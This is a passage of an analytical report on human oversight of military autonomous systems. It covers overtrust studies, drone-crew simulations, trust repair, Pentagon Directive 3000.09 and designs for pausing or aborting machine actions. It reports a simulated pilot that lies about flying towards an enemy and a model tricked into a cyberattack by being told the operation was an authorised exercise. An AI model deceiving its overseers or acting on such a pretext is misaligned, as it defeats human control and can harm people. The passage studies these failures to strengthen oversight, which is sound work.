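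An explanation is more useful if the operator can check it against something else. The drone could show the image beside the most similar pipe lorries from its training data, or list what it had not been able to see, such as a launch rail. HFES wants machines to show how well they are performing and how well they can handle coming situations, which would at least warn a supervisor before a difficult stretch. All of this still takes time to read, and a fighter pilot may have no time for even a good explanation.

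There is little evidence that displaying uncertainty helps. Shaw and Nave recommend confidence scores but did not test them, and participants in the aircraft experiments were told only about the adviser's general record. Holbrook's robot told people that it could be wrong, and they followed it anyway. A general warning like this doesn't show people which answers to doubt. A confidence score for each case might work better, provided that it reflects the base rate on the road in question rather than the base rate in the test.

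Another proposal is to make people decide before they see the machine's advice. Participants in Holbrook's experiments and in both aircraft experiments did this, and many still switched after seeing the advice. None of these experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so deciding beforehand may have helped somewhat. Holbrook and colleagues also suggest giving advice only on request. They cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that force people to think reduced overtrust in a meal-planning task. But Shaw and Nave's chatbot answered only when asked, and people still followed most of its wrong answers.

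A first decision is more valuable if the person cannot drop it without a check. Holbrook's first group was right 72.1% of the time before the robot spoke and 53.8% after it disagreed. If a disagreement stopped the attack until a third source had checked the target, the team could still use the person's original judgement. In the lorry case, an operator who wrote "lorry" before he saw the drone's label would trigger a second look, even if the label then persuaded him that he was wrong.

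Feedback has the best support. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 450 people worked on the same kind of puzzles. Some received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed its right answers slightly more often. Because the same group received both the rewards and the feedback, their effects can't be separated. This group still accepted most of the wrong answers.

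Operators in combat rarely find out quickly whether they were right, but instructors can tell them in a simulator. Instructors can also plant errors, much as airport security inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Planting one error in every 200 actions would raise the rate an operator encounters from 1 in 10,000 to about 51 in 10,000, which gives the operator practice and a reason to keep looking. Planting errors in recorded missions is far safer than doing so with a live weapon.

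Training must teach people when to trust a machine as well as when to doubt it. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification. Instructors should therefore count how often trainees reject correct advice, as well as how often they accept wrong advice.

### From the laboratory to combat

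Holbrook and colleagues state that their task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats, and they call for tests with soldiers and police officers. West Point cadets are closer to the relevant population, but they have not yet commanded anyone in a war. Most of the experiments also tested people one at a time. In a strike cell, a colleague may catch an error that one operator accepts, or accept it because the operator did.

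Enke and colleagues' students made nearly the same mistakes even with a great deal of money at stake, so soldiers may not be more careful just because lives depend on them. Fear of killing somebody may affect people differently from money, though, since Holbrook's participants were somewhat less willing to reverse an answer that would spare people than one that would kill them. Combat also brings fatigue, noise and an enemy who wants the machine to be wrong, which on-screen puzzles don't reproduce.

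Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 experiments and field studies of people working with AI and called for more research that follows teams over time and in their real settings. Time matters because trust grows with experience. The volunteers in these experiments worked with an unfamiliar machine that was wrong in about half the rounds. If Lyell and Coiera are correct, a drone operator who has watched a machine be right for months is more likely to miss its next error than the experiments suggest.

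The experiments also leave out errors of omission. Participants always received an opinion that they could accept or reject, whereas the Maven users who expected the software to flag stale intelligence received no warning. Researchers could test this by having people supervise a machine that sometimes fails without any alert, and recording how often they notice. With realistic error rates, this would take a very large number of decisions. If errors occur once in 10,000 decisions, observing 30 of them requires 300,000 decisions, or 25,000 volunteers who make 12 each. A long exercise is more practical. The 62 cadets who spent three months in a simulated command centre could have made that many decisions at a rate of about 54 a day each.

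## What teams do when the autonomous teammate fails

A team that has noticed an error still has to correct it, work around it or stop the action before it does harm. In the formula for expected catastrophes, r is the probability that the team does so in time. The most detailed evidence comes from Arizona State University experiments that the US Office of Naval Research helped fund. Volunteers flew a simulated reconnaissance drone with a pilot they believed to be a computer program. The researchers made the pilot or the equipment fail at set moments and recorded whether each crew overcame each failure. This measures noticing and responding together (d × r), because a crew that did nothing may have missed the failure or seen it and not known what to do.

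### A crew with a hidden human pilot

The simulator imitates the ground control station of the Predator, a US Air Force drone, and the crew uses it to photograph targets on the ground. The navigator plans the route and tells the pilot the altitude and speed limits for the next target. The pilot flies the aircraft. The photographer sets the camera, agrees on a suitable altitude and speed with the pilot, takes the picture and tells the others whether it is good enough for them to move on. They communicate only by text chat, and each has information that the others need. A mission lasts up to 40 minutes and usually includes 11 to 13 targets. The crew starts each target with 1,000 points and loses one point for every second the aircraft spends near the target and 200 points for a missed photograph.

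In the experiments on failures, a trained researcher in another room played the pilot and pretended to be a "synthetic" teammate. Psychologists call this the Wizard of Oz method. The researcher followed a script and used only the limited vocabulary of a real program built for the same job in an earlier project. The navigator and photographer received lists of phrases the supposed program could understand.

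The method lets researchers make the machine fail in the same way and at the same moment for every crew, which they could not do with a real program. But the pilot can make only scripted mistakes, which cannot include a fault that nobody has foreseen, such as the false missile in the second fatal Patriot shootdown.

### How one member changes the others

*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) brings together three of these experiments. The first tested how people behave when they believe the pilot is a machine. The pilot in all 20 crews was a human volunteer who wrote ordinary English, but in ten crews the researchers told the navigator and photographer that the pilot was synthetic. Those crews liked the pilot more, found the work less demanding and offered the pilot more suggestions, but they also planned less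 and handled targets less efficiently. With only ten crews in each group, the result is tentative, but it suggests that making the machine more capable would not be enough to get people to coordinate with it as they do with each other.

In the second experiment, the pilot was the real program in ten crews, an untrained volunteer in another ten, and in the last ten a researcher who asked for each piece of information at the right time. The program could not handle ambiguous messages and sometimes malfunctioned when it received one. Crews with the program matched those with an untrained pilot on the overall mission score and in overcoming unexpected problems, but handled targets less efficiently. Crews with the researcher did best on all three measures.

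Much of the difference was in who volunteered information. The program requested what it needed but did not anticipate what its teammates needed, and crews that flew with it sent more messages asking for information than offering it. Demir and colleagues call this effect entrainment, meaning that one member's communication habits spread to the rest of the team. A machine that never volunteers information may therefore make its human teammates less likely to warn each other.

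The researchers also measured how regular each crew's communication was. They recorded which members sent messages in each minute of a mission, then calculated determinism, the share of recurring moments that belonged to longer repeated sequences. Determinism ranges from 0% for a crew that never repeats a sequence to 100% for one whose pattern repeats perfectly. Among three example crews from the second experiment, it was 52% for the crew with the program, 47% for the one with the researcher and 34% for the one with the untrained volunteer.

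Demir and colleagues describe these patterns as rigid, flexible ("metastable" in their terms) or unstable. A rigid crew keeps to one pattern whatever happens. In an unstable crew, nobody can predict when information will arrive. A flexible crew has a routine for ordinary targets, departs from it when something goes wrong and then returns to it. The repeated sequences in the program's crew tended to be stretches in which all three members were silent, so rigidity here does not mean busy, drilled communication.

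Flexible crews performed best, but their flexibility may not have caused the better results. The researcher who played the pilot knew the task thoroughly and prompted the others at the right moments, which could have produced both the flexibility and the results.

### Lost displays, misunderstandings and a hijack

In the third experiment, 20 crews each flew ten missions over two days that were one or two weeks apart. The first mission had no failures. Each of the others included one automation failure and one autonomy failure, and the last ended with a hijack. The table describes these failures, along with the cut link and the power-down, which the researchers added in a later experiment with 30 crews.

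| Failure | Type | What went wrong | What the crew had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographer's display | Automation | The photographer could not see the next target or the time and distance to the current one | Get the figures from a colleague's screen |
| Pilot's display | Automation | The pilot could not see altitude or airspeed | Send the pilot the missing figures |
| Cut link | Automation | The photographer could receive messages from the pilot but not send any | Relay messages through the navigator |
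| Power-down | Automation | The crew's screens went dark one after another, then restarted | Realise that everyone had the problem and share settings early |
| Repeated question | Autonomy | The pilot kept asking for information it had already received | Resend the correct information until the pilot understood |
| Wrong settings | Autonomy | The pilot misunderstood a message and used the wrong altitude or speed | Spot the mistake and repeat the correct settings |
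| Early departure | Autonomy | The pilot left before the photographer could take a good picture | Tell the pilot to go back |
| Hijack | Seizure | The pilot flew towards an enemy position and lied about its course | Alert an intelligence officer outside the crew |

Crews had five to seven minutes to deal with most failures and ten minutes for the hijack. *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, by McNeese, Demir and colleagues, reports success rates for 22 crews in what appears to be the same experiment. Crews overcame 65% of automation failures, 64% of autonomy failures and 41% of hijacks. Nine of the 22 crews overcame the hijack, compared with about 14 if they had handled it as well as the pilot's other failures.

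During training, the researchers pointed out the enemy position to the navigator and said that the crew should avoid it and alert intelligence if the aircraft headed there. More than half the crews failed to act on this warning many hours of flying later.

There are several possible reasons. The hijack came at the end of the final mission, which was also the busiest, so the crews may have been tired or overloaded. It happened only once, so they had no practice. It was also the only failure that the pilot concealed. A crew could discover it only by comparing the pilot's messages with the aircraft's course, whereas confusion such as repeatedly asking the same question is visible in the messages themselves. The hijack was also the only failure that required a message to someone outside the crew. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. A real attacker would probably also choose a busy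 moment.

Across the ten missions, crews became better at overcoming automation failures and worse at overcoming autonomy failures. People may have given up on an unreliable autonomous pilot, but the schedule of failures could also explain the decline. In each of the last three missions, the pilot failed by using the wrong settings, which is harder to spot than a repeated question.

Demir and colleagues compare two crews from the final mission. The better crew wrote more messages during every failure and overcame them all, including the hijack. The weaker crew wrote more only when a display failed. Its navigator sent nothing during the autonomy failure, and its photographer was apparently unaware of the hijack. They call the better crew's communication more rigid, but their determinism figures, 48% for the better crew and 54% for the weaker one, indicate the opposite. A six-point gap between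 two crews proves little about flexibility. The crews differed more tellingly in whether people kept writing to each other when the pilot failed.

The chat logs of the 22 crews support this. In the best crews, unprompted messages rose from 1.18 a minute in routine flight to 1.59 during automation failures and 2.04 during autonomy failures. In the weakest crews, they rose from 0.94 to 1.42 and 1.50, so the rate was nearly the same for both kinds of failure. The best crews also asked more questions during autonomy failures. The total number of messages did not distinguish good crews from bad ones, so telling crews to talk more would probably not help much.

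### Two kinds of training

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tested whether a short course could help crews recover better from failures. They gave 30 crews one of three kinds of training, with ten crews for each kind, and then had them fly five missions. The first mission had no failures, and the other four had two each.

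All the crews learned the controls and flew a practice mission. The control group received nothing further. In the coordination group, the pilot set an example during practice by sending its own information sooner and asking colleagues for missing information after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60. The researchers told the calibration group that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes. The pilot then responded late during practice, and a researcher told the crew to resend the message.

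Johnson and colleagues found that coordination training improved recovery from autonomy failures compared with the control group, but made no measurable difference for automation failures. Calibration training did not improve recovery from either type of failure. They had instead expected coordination training to help with automation failures, because a crew with a blank screen has to share information quickly, and calibration training to help with autonomy failures, because a crew that knows the pilot's limits should spot its mistakes and persist.

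The pattern makes sense in hindsight, because the coordination group had practised sending routine information early, and a confused pilot needs that information again. When a link is cut, the crew has to find a new route for the message, which nobody had practised. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the training was not varied enough to prepare crews to improvise like this. Earlier research had found that disrupting a team's usual way of working during training helps people handle new situations, so an army could combine this method with coordination training.

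Coordination training also changed how the whole crew communicated. The researchers divided the number of messages that offered information by the number that requested it, so a crew that sends 30 offers and 20 requests scores 1.5. A higher score suggests that crew members anticipate what others need. Crews with coordination training scored higher than both other groups, although the pilot had modelled the behaviour for only 40 minutes. They were also more efficient at targets than the control group, but not significantly more so than the calibration group.

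One prediction about calibration training did succeed. After the last mission, crews with this training agreed more strongly with the statement "I trusted the pilot" than the other crews did. No such effect appeared in a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill. By then the pilot had misunderstood messages, lost track of targets and lied about flying towards the enemy, so the trained crews' trust, though robust, may no longer have been calibrated.

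The task's design may also have hidden a benefit of calibration. Only the pilot could fly the aircraft, so a crew that doubted it could only keep trying or give up. Knowing accurately when the machine is unreliable is more useful to a crew that can take manual control, call another aircraft or abort the mission.

These results come from small groups of ten crews each. Each crew faced three autonomy failures, including the hijack, which Johnson and colleagues count as one, so there were about 30 attempts per group. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have lacked the statistical power to detect some effects. It provides good evidence that modelling timely communication is worth trying, but its failure to find a benefit from teaching people about a machine's limits is weak evidence that such teaching does not help recovery.

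### How quickly a crew reorganises

Grimm, Gorman and colleagues, in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, reanalysed the 22-crew and 30-crew experiments to find out what happens between a failure and a recovery. They tracked 39 features of the system every second, including who was sending messages, which controls people were using and what the aircraft was doing. They then measured how varied these states were within a moving two-minute window:

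entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the window that the system spends in state i. If the system stays in one state, the entropy is zero. If it divides its time equally among four states, the entropy is 2, and among eight states it is 3. Rising entropy after a failure means that the crew and the aircraft are doing a greater variety of things. For each failure, Grimm and colleagues timed when the entropy first crossed a statistical limit, when it peaked and when it was last beyond the limit. They interpret these times as when the crew starts to respond, has adapted and has recovered.

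Crews that reached these points sooner mostly performed better. In the 22-crew experiment, the correlation between the times for the aircraft's movements and efficiency at the target was about −0.33 during autonomy failures, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation between cases. Some correlations were stronger in the 30-crew experiment, around −0.5 for the hijack and for a failure that combined a lost display with an early departure. But Grimm and colleagues examined 192 correlations in the first experiment alone, of which about ten would pass the usual significance test by chance, and a few went in the opposite direction. They therefore concentrated on the larger correlations.

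All crews changed their behaviour more during failures than in routine flight, and in simple cases they changed it more when the pilot failed than when a display failed. The best crews did not change their behaviour more than the worst. Speed seems to matter more than the amount of change, so instructors using this measure should look at how soon a crew starts to change its behaviour.

Grimm and colleagues also compared each crew's score on the target where the failure occurred with its score on the next one. In 29 cases the crew did well on both, in 19 it did badly on both, and in nine it did badly during the failure but recovered on the next target. These cases add up to 57, although only 52 crews took part. Researchers count both steady performance and later recovery as resilience. Recovery is almost as good as steady performance for a reconnaissance crew, which loses only a photograph,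 but a crew that bombs the wrong building has caused a high-consequence event even if it does well on the next target.

### From noticing to resuming

Together, the failures suggest an order in which a crew should respond. First, someone notices that the machine's behaviour or messages no longer fit the task. That person tells the teammate who can act on it, and the crew works around the fault or corrects the machine. If the fault could endanger others, someone reports it outside the team. The crew resumes the mission only after these steps.

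These experiments did not test the sequence as a drill, but each step was either one that some crews failed or the only way to overcome a particular failure. The weaker crew in the final mission did not notice the problem. When a link was cut, the photographer's messages could no longer reach the pilot, so the obvious teammate was the wrong one to write to. Messages within the crew were not enough to resolve the hijack.

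The crew needs a rough diagnosis to choose between a workaround and a correction. If a display has failed, the pilot's judgement is still sound and the crew should supply the missing figures. If the pilot has misunderstood, the crew should repeat the instruction and check that the aircraft responds. If an enemy has taken control, repeating the instruction wastes time and may reveal that the crew has noticed. Any of these faults could produce the same sign, such as an aircraft at the wrong altitude. The crew could narrow them down by asking the pilot to state its readings and comparing them with a screen that has a separate data source.

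Each added step also gives a response another chance to fail. If a crew completes each of five steps 90% of the time, and the steps succeed or fail independently, it completes all five only 59% of the time. Training that raises one step to 100% increases this to about 66%. This is another reason for an armed team to hold fire as soon as anyone reports that the machine is behaving oddly, and to diagnose the problem afterwards. Whether the person who notices can order the team to hold fire depends on the chain of command.

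Reports to people outside the team deserve as much practice as the other reports, even though crews rarely need to make them. In the USS Gettysburg shootdown, people recognised the mistake quickly, but nearly five minutes passed without an order to cease fire. The simulated crews had an easier job because they knew from training whom to tell, had a working channel to that person, and did not need to persuade a superior that he was wrong.

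### Trust after a failure

If the machine stays in the team after a failure, people have to decide how much to rely on it next time. In the ten-mission experiment, McNeese and colleagues found that average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale between the first day and the second, which is reasonable given that the pilot failed in almost every mission. Members of low-performing crews also trusted their human colleagues less, and were more likely to say, for instance, that they wished they could keep an eye on each other. McNeese and colleagues conclude that low trust harms performance but concede that poor performance may cause low trust. Since they measured trust only after each day's flying, the data fit both explanations.

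Some designers want machines to repair trust as people do, by apologising. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, tested this approach with 64 civilians and 65 Dutch military personnel. Participants watched videos filmed from the viewpoint of someone searching two abandoned houses with a small drone scouting ahead. On the first floor, the drone correctly warned of an obstacle. On the second, it reported that the way was clear, but the searcher then met a thief or a smoking bomb, neither of which did any harm. The drone then apologised to half the participants for putting them in danger and blamed a faulty camera signal or faulty object detection. It said nothing to the others. On the third floor, it gave another piece of advice.

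The error cut civilians' trust from 4.45 to 2.73 on a six-point scale, and soldiers' trust from 4.19 to 2.71. Trust then partly recovered in both groups, even without an apology. Civilians' trust rose by 0.80 points with an apology and 0.34 without one. The apology made no significant difference among soldiers. In a later discussion, some soldiers said a soldier might well admit "I was wrong" but would rarely say "I am sorry".

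That explanation is plausible, but the results do not prove that soldiers and civilians react differently. Kox and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, and an effect can by chance be statistically significant in one group but not the other. The apology also combined regret with an explanation, so it is unclear which part helped the civilians. A blunt report of the fault might work as well as the apology for both groups.

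Designers may also be wrong to want the apology to raise trust. Civilians trusted the drone more after it told people that its camera or object detection was faulty, although nothing suggested that anyone had repaired it. The same fault could have made the drone miss another bomb on the third floor. A more useful message would include which part had failed, whether it was still failing and which earlier advice depended on it. This might lower trust, but the drop would be justified.

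Stating uncertainty in advance has a better justification. In one of the two houses, the drone added a percentage to its advice, for example that it was 70% certain the floor was clear. Both groups trusted the drone slightly more overall when it did this, and among civilians the error reduced trust less. The smaller loss of trust is rational if the drone's confidence is calibrated, because one mistake at 70% certainty is weak evidence that the drone is unreliable. A searcher who hears "70%" should also move more carefully, but participants only watched videos and rated their trust, so the study did not measure whether they would have entered the room differently.

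### Rank, appearance and blame

People also have to decide who was at fault. Their judgement affects whether they correct their own mistakes, and it may depend on things unrelated to the failure. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (Gall and Stanton, 2024), 31 people played a simple air-traffic game in which they guided aircraft around a danger zone to a landing strip. Each played 24 short rounds with an artificial partner that recommended routes. The partner appeared either as a man with a voice or as a silent machine. It wore one, two or three stars, which made it a subordinate, an equal or a superior to the participants, who all had two. Every partner gave advice with the same error rates.

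Participants blamed the human-like partner more when it outranked them, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale. In difficult rounds, the difference was 0.92 points, and participants also blamed a human-like subordinate less than a machine-like one. They were more likely to accept advice from human-like partners than from machine-like ones, and from subordinates than from superiors. Gall and Stanton had expected participants to accept advice from human-like superiors more often than from human-like subordinates, since soldiers often trust a senior officer's advice because of his rank.

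The findings on rank are uncertain. After each round, participants rated whether their partner was a leader or a follower, and the ratings did not differ between ranks, so many people may not have seen the stars as a sign of authority. Gall and Stanton urge caution for this reason, though a few participants did mention the stars in their written answers. The trust analysis also covers 8,195 recommendations but only 31 people, and it appears to treat each response as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

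Gall and Stanton conclude that a human-like subordinate makes people accept more of the blame themselves. But they asked only how much the partner was at fault, and someone who blames the partner less may blame bad luck or the rules of the game rather than themselves. A safer conclusion is that a machine's appearance, and perhaps its rank, can change how much people blame it even when its performance stays the same. Investigators should therefore compare a crew's account of what went wrong with recorded data. Giving a targeting program a face and a friendly voice may also make people less critical of it after it fails.

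### From photographs to weapons

The drone crews came mostly from a university community, and the researchers paid them $10 an hour. They could become skilled at the simulator within a day, but they had not trained together for months or learned military habits of reporting. Professional crews might do better because they practise emergencies, or worse because long experience with a reliable machine has made them less watchful. Kox's participants were serving soldiers, but they watched a video alone at a computer and had no team to warn.

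The scripted pilot had a small vocabulary and repeated its question when it could not interpret a message. A current language model handles ordinary English far better, so it would probably fail this way less often, but it might give a fluent and mistaken reply, as the chatbot did in the report on the Chinese ship. Such a failure would be less obvious than a repeated question and more like the hijack, because the crew would have to compare the machine's words with what the aircraft was doing. The 64% success rate for autonomy failures may therefore be too optimistic for a modern teammate, even if it fails less often.

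The task was also forgiving. A crew that missed a photograph lost 200 points and flew on. Crews had at least five minutes to solve most problems, far longer than the Patriot crew had when it shot down the Tornado, and they never had to weigh the risk of missing a threat against the risk of a wrongful attack.

The crews also had no commander. The navigator, photographer and pilot worked as equals, and a researcher acted as the intelligence officer, who received warnings but gave no orders. In an armed unit, the person who notices a failure may have to convince a commander who trusts the machine, wants the mission to succeed and is listening to several other reports. An experiment with serving crews could include such a commander and give the machine a fault that only the most junior member can see. The researchers could then measure how long the warning takes to reach the commander and how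 long the commander takes to act on it.

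## Who may authorise, stop or override an action, and how fast

The crews in the drone experiments had no commander, so anyone who noticed a fault could act on it. In an armed unit, a junior operator who sees that the machine is about to attack the wrong vehicle may have no authority to stop it. Because an engagement may leave no time to ask, commanders try to decide before an operation how much evidence a crew needs to fire, where and for how long a machine may act, and who may call off an attack.

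### Authority given in advance

American and other NATO air-defence units work under a weapons control order, which sets how sure a crew must be of a target before firing.

| Order | When the crew may fire | An aircraft the crew cannot identify |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a direct order | The crew holds fire |
| Weapons tight | Only at targets it has positively identified as hostile | The crew holds fire |
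| Weapons free | At any target it has not positively identified as friendly | The crew may fire |

A returning jet with a dead transponder is fairly safe under weapons tight, because the crew cannot show that it is hostile, but under weapons free its failure to reply exposes it to fire. All of these orders still allow a unit to defend itself. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 believed a missile was coming straight at them, so even weapons hold would have let them fire. A commander who wants to protect friendly aircraft therefore also has to control what the computer classifies as an attack on the battery.

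An autonomous weapon needs limits of place, time and target as well, because it chooses some of its own movements. In the lorry case, the commander might let the drone search one valley for two hours and attack only truck-mounted rocket launchers. The time limit matters because people move into places that were empty when the commander last looked. Because these limits are exact, they are easy to program but sometimes wrong. The drone would not attack a launcher 50 metres outside the permitted area, even if the launcher were about to fire on the patrol. Someone must have the authority to widen the area, and the drone's crew must know who that is.

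More people can be given the power to abort than the power to fire. Under two-person control, two people must agree before a weapon can be used, but one should be enough to stop it. However, giving more people the power to abort also means that more sound attacks will be stopped by mistake. If five people can each call off an attack, and each independently stops 1% of sound attacks in error, about 5% of sound attacks will be called off. This hardly matters if a drone can circle and try again, but it matters a great deal if the target is a missile heading for a ship.

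### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires them to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and it never uses the phrase "human in the loop". The system's screen must be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The directive also requires clear procedures for operators to switch functions on and off.

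An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. The weapon may need a new review if engineers substantially change its algorithms, or if commanders want to use it against different targets or in different surroundings. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the process in cases of urgent military need.

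Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review. Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous depends on how precisely the operator chooses the target. A particular formation of tanks counts as a selected target group, but a model of tank does not. A drone that an operator sends to attack a particular launcher is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that may attack any launcher it finds is autonomous. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt from review, provided that they select equipment and not people as targets. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines.

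The exemption for defensive weapons makes sense because an incoming missile leaves so little time. It would probably cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode today, because it depends on what the weapon is meant to hit. In both fatal Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the crews meant to hit a missile.

The directive does not define "appropriate". One commander might study each target for ten minutes while another approves a whole area for a week, and both could say they had exercised an appropriate level of judgement. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, did not clarify the term when he told a conference that "we have to have appropriate human judgment at every level" (Hindustan Times, *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*).

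The standard is vague for good reason, since a rule strict enough for a planned strike on a building would disable a ship's missile defence, while one loose enough for missile defence would permit careless strikes. But the standard works only if somebody makes it precise for each weapon, and outsiders cannot tell whether that happens. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has revealed little about how it applies the directive.

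For a report in October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. KJZZ reports that three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The officials' answers suggest that written policy reaches engineers unevenly, but they do not show that anyone broke the directive, because some of the projects were at an early stage and the survey covered tools as well as weapons.

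### The overdue revision and other countries' rules

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive, which passed on 3 September, and requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year after the update. The new version should ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but the memorandum also requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian article based on Washington Post reporting, reports that the Pentagon had not published a new version by the end of September. No published revision had been found by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy.

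Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum to warn that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy would have a reason to trick an American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, because that country might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep authority over lethal force with humans (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

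Britain's wording is as open as America's. In its 2022 policy on military AI, Britain opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", and says it has no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. China took a narrower position in a 2022 paper for United Nations talks. It proposed a ban on lethal weapons that operate without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn to exceed what people expect of them. If the ban covers only weapons with all these features, an off switch would exempt a weapon even if nobody could use it in time.

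Adevărul reports that the United States and Russia had several provisions removed from a draft international text at talks in Geneva in September, including one that would have required a person to verify targets identified by AI. On 21 November, states agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons without deciding whether it will be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

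### The time budget

None of these rules gives a number of seconds, though a right to stop an attack is worthless to someone who cannot use it in time. A stop succeeds only if

time to detect + time to understand + time to obtain authority + time to carry out the stop < time left before harm

In an invented example, a drone has begun an attack on the wrong vehicle and will hit it in 30 seconds. The operator needs 8 seconds to notice the error and 10 to understand it. Reaching the commander and getting permission to abort takes another 15, and the abort command takes 4 to reach the drone and turn it away. The total is 37 seconds, which is 7 seconds too late. If the commander has already delegated the authority to abort to the operator, the total is 22 seconds, and the drone turns away 8 seconds before it would have hit the vehicle.

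Better sensors would help much less than delegating authority to the operator. Even if the operator noticed the error instantly, the original procedure would take 29 seconds, leaving a margin of one second. Delegation needs no new equipment, but the commander has to do it beforehand and the operator has to be certain that he has the authority. If he spends 15 seconds wondering whether he may press the button, he loses the time that delegation was meant to save.

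Even if the shorter procedure takes 22 seconds on average, it will overrun the 30 seconds about one time in 18, assuming a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. A commander should therefore plan for a slow response by a tired crew. If jamming cuts the link to the drone, the last step never finishes, however quickly people decide.

As in the invented example, the delay on USS Gettysburg came between understanding the mistake and getting an order to stop. If anyone who saw a friendly track had been able to halt the engagement, the crew would have had a chance to save the second jet.

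### Oktenli's proposal

Delegating the authority to abort does not help if the machine finishes its action before a person can notice anything. Burak Oktenli, who studies how to govern authority in autonomous systems, addressed this problem in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He argues that American policy requires human judgement but provides no mechanism to ensure that anyone exercises it before the machine acts.

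He also argues that review can come too late. If a machine acts by default while a person supervises, any action it completes before the person can intervene is in practice unauthorised. The commander must then answer for a decision he never made. An enemy who knows how slowly the supervisor reacts can also plan around the delay.

An autonomous system breaks a task into small steps, such as moving, scanning and opening a file. Each step looks harmless, but the harm comes from how they combine, so a check that examines each step separately will approve them all. The system may also take hundreds of steps a minute.

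Oktenli also distrusts safeguards built into the AI model itself. In November 2025, an AI company disclosed a cyberattack on about 30 organisations in which a model had carried out most of the attack. State-linked attackers had deceived the model by presenting the operation as an authorised defensive exercise. Safeguards inside a model share its blind spots, so an enemy who controls the model's inputs may be able to change which actions it treats as permitted.

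He therefore wants a separate mechanism, outside the AI system, to decide whether an action may go ahead. It would sit at the point of action, for instance between the targeting software and the weapon's release, preferably in hardware that the AI cannot control. Enemy arguments could not sway the mechanism because it would not process them. It would also work for AI systems whose internals the army cannot inspect, since the mechanism governs only what those systems may do.

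This mechanism would pause for a fixed time before any high-stakes action and abort the action if authorisation did not arrive in time. The permission needed would depend on what the action affected. A drone could move or collect more sensor data by itself, but a strike near protected civilian buildings would need a person's explicit approval. The system would also involve a person when its inputs became less trustworthy or when a proposed action did not match its own assessment. The operator would see only four outcomes: act, hand over to a human, hold or abort.

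If the drone pauses by default, a late decision means only that it does not attack, whereas in the 30-second example a late decision lets the missile hit the wrong vehicle. The pause also gives a hurried operator who doubts the machine a safe choice before he has worked out the right answer.

His treatment of sequences is weaker because permission that depends on the target still applies to one action at a time. A drone could therefore approach a border through a series of moves that each count as low-risk. The mechanism would also need limits on the whole sequence, such as a minimum distance from the border or a maximum number of attacks before a person reviews the results.

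The mechanism also would not catch a mistake that people have authorised. In the Minab strike, people approved a target listed in the database as a military site, so a device that required approval would have received it. Oktenli reports no trial of his design. A trial would have to measure how often operators rush to approve an attack because they fear the window will close, since the pause itself could create that pressure.

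### When waiting is dangerous

Oktenli rejects slowing autonomy to human speed, because an enemy would not do the same. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues this more strongly. It says that AI can reduce the time for observing and orienting almost to zero, but that the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision, so an opponent who removes the person will be faster by orders of magnitude. The article limits this argument to situations in which speed decides the outcome, and favours human decisions in most planning, intelligence and personnel work.

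The best evidence for acting at machine speed comes from cyber defence. A tracker called the Zero Day Clock measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. This time fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. A defender whose repair waits two days for a reviewer will often be too late. A bad repair may break a network, but people can usually reverse it. They cannot reverse a missile strike, so the case for machine speed does not carry over directly to missiles.

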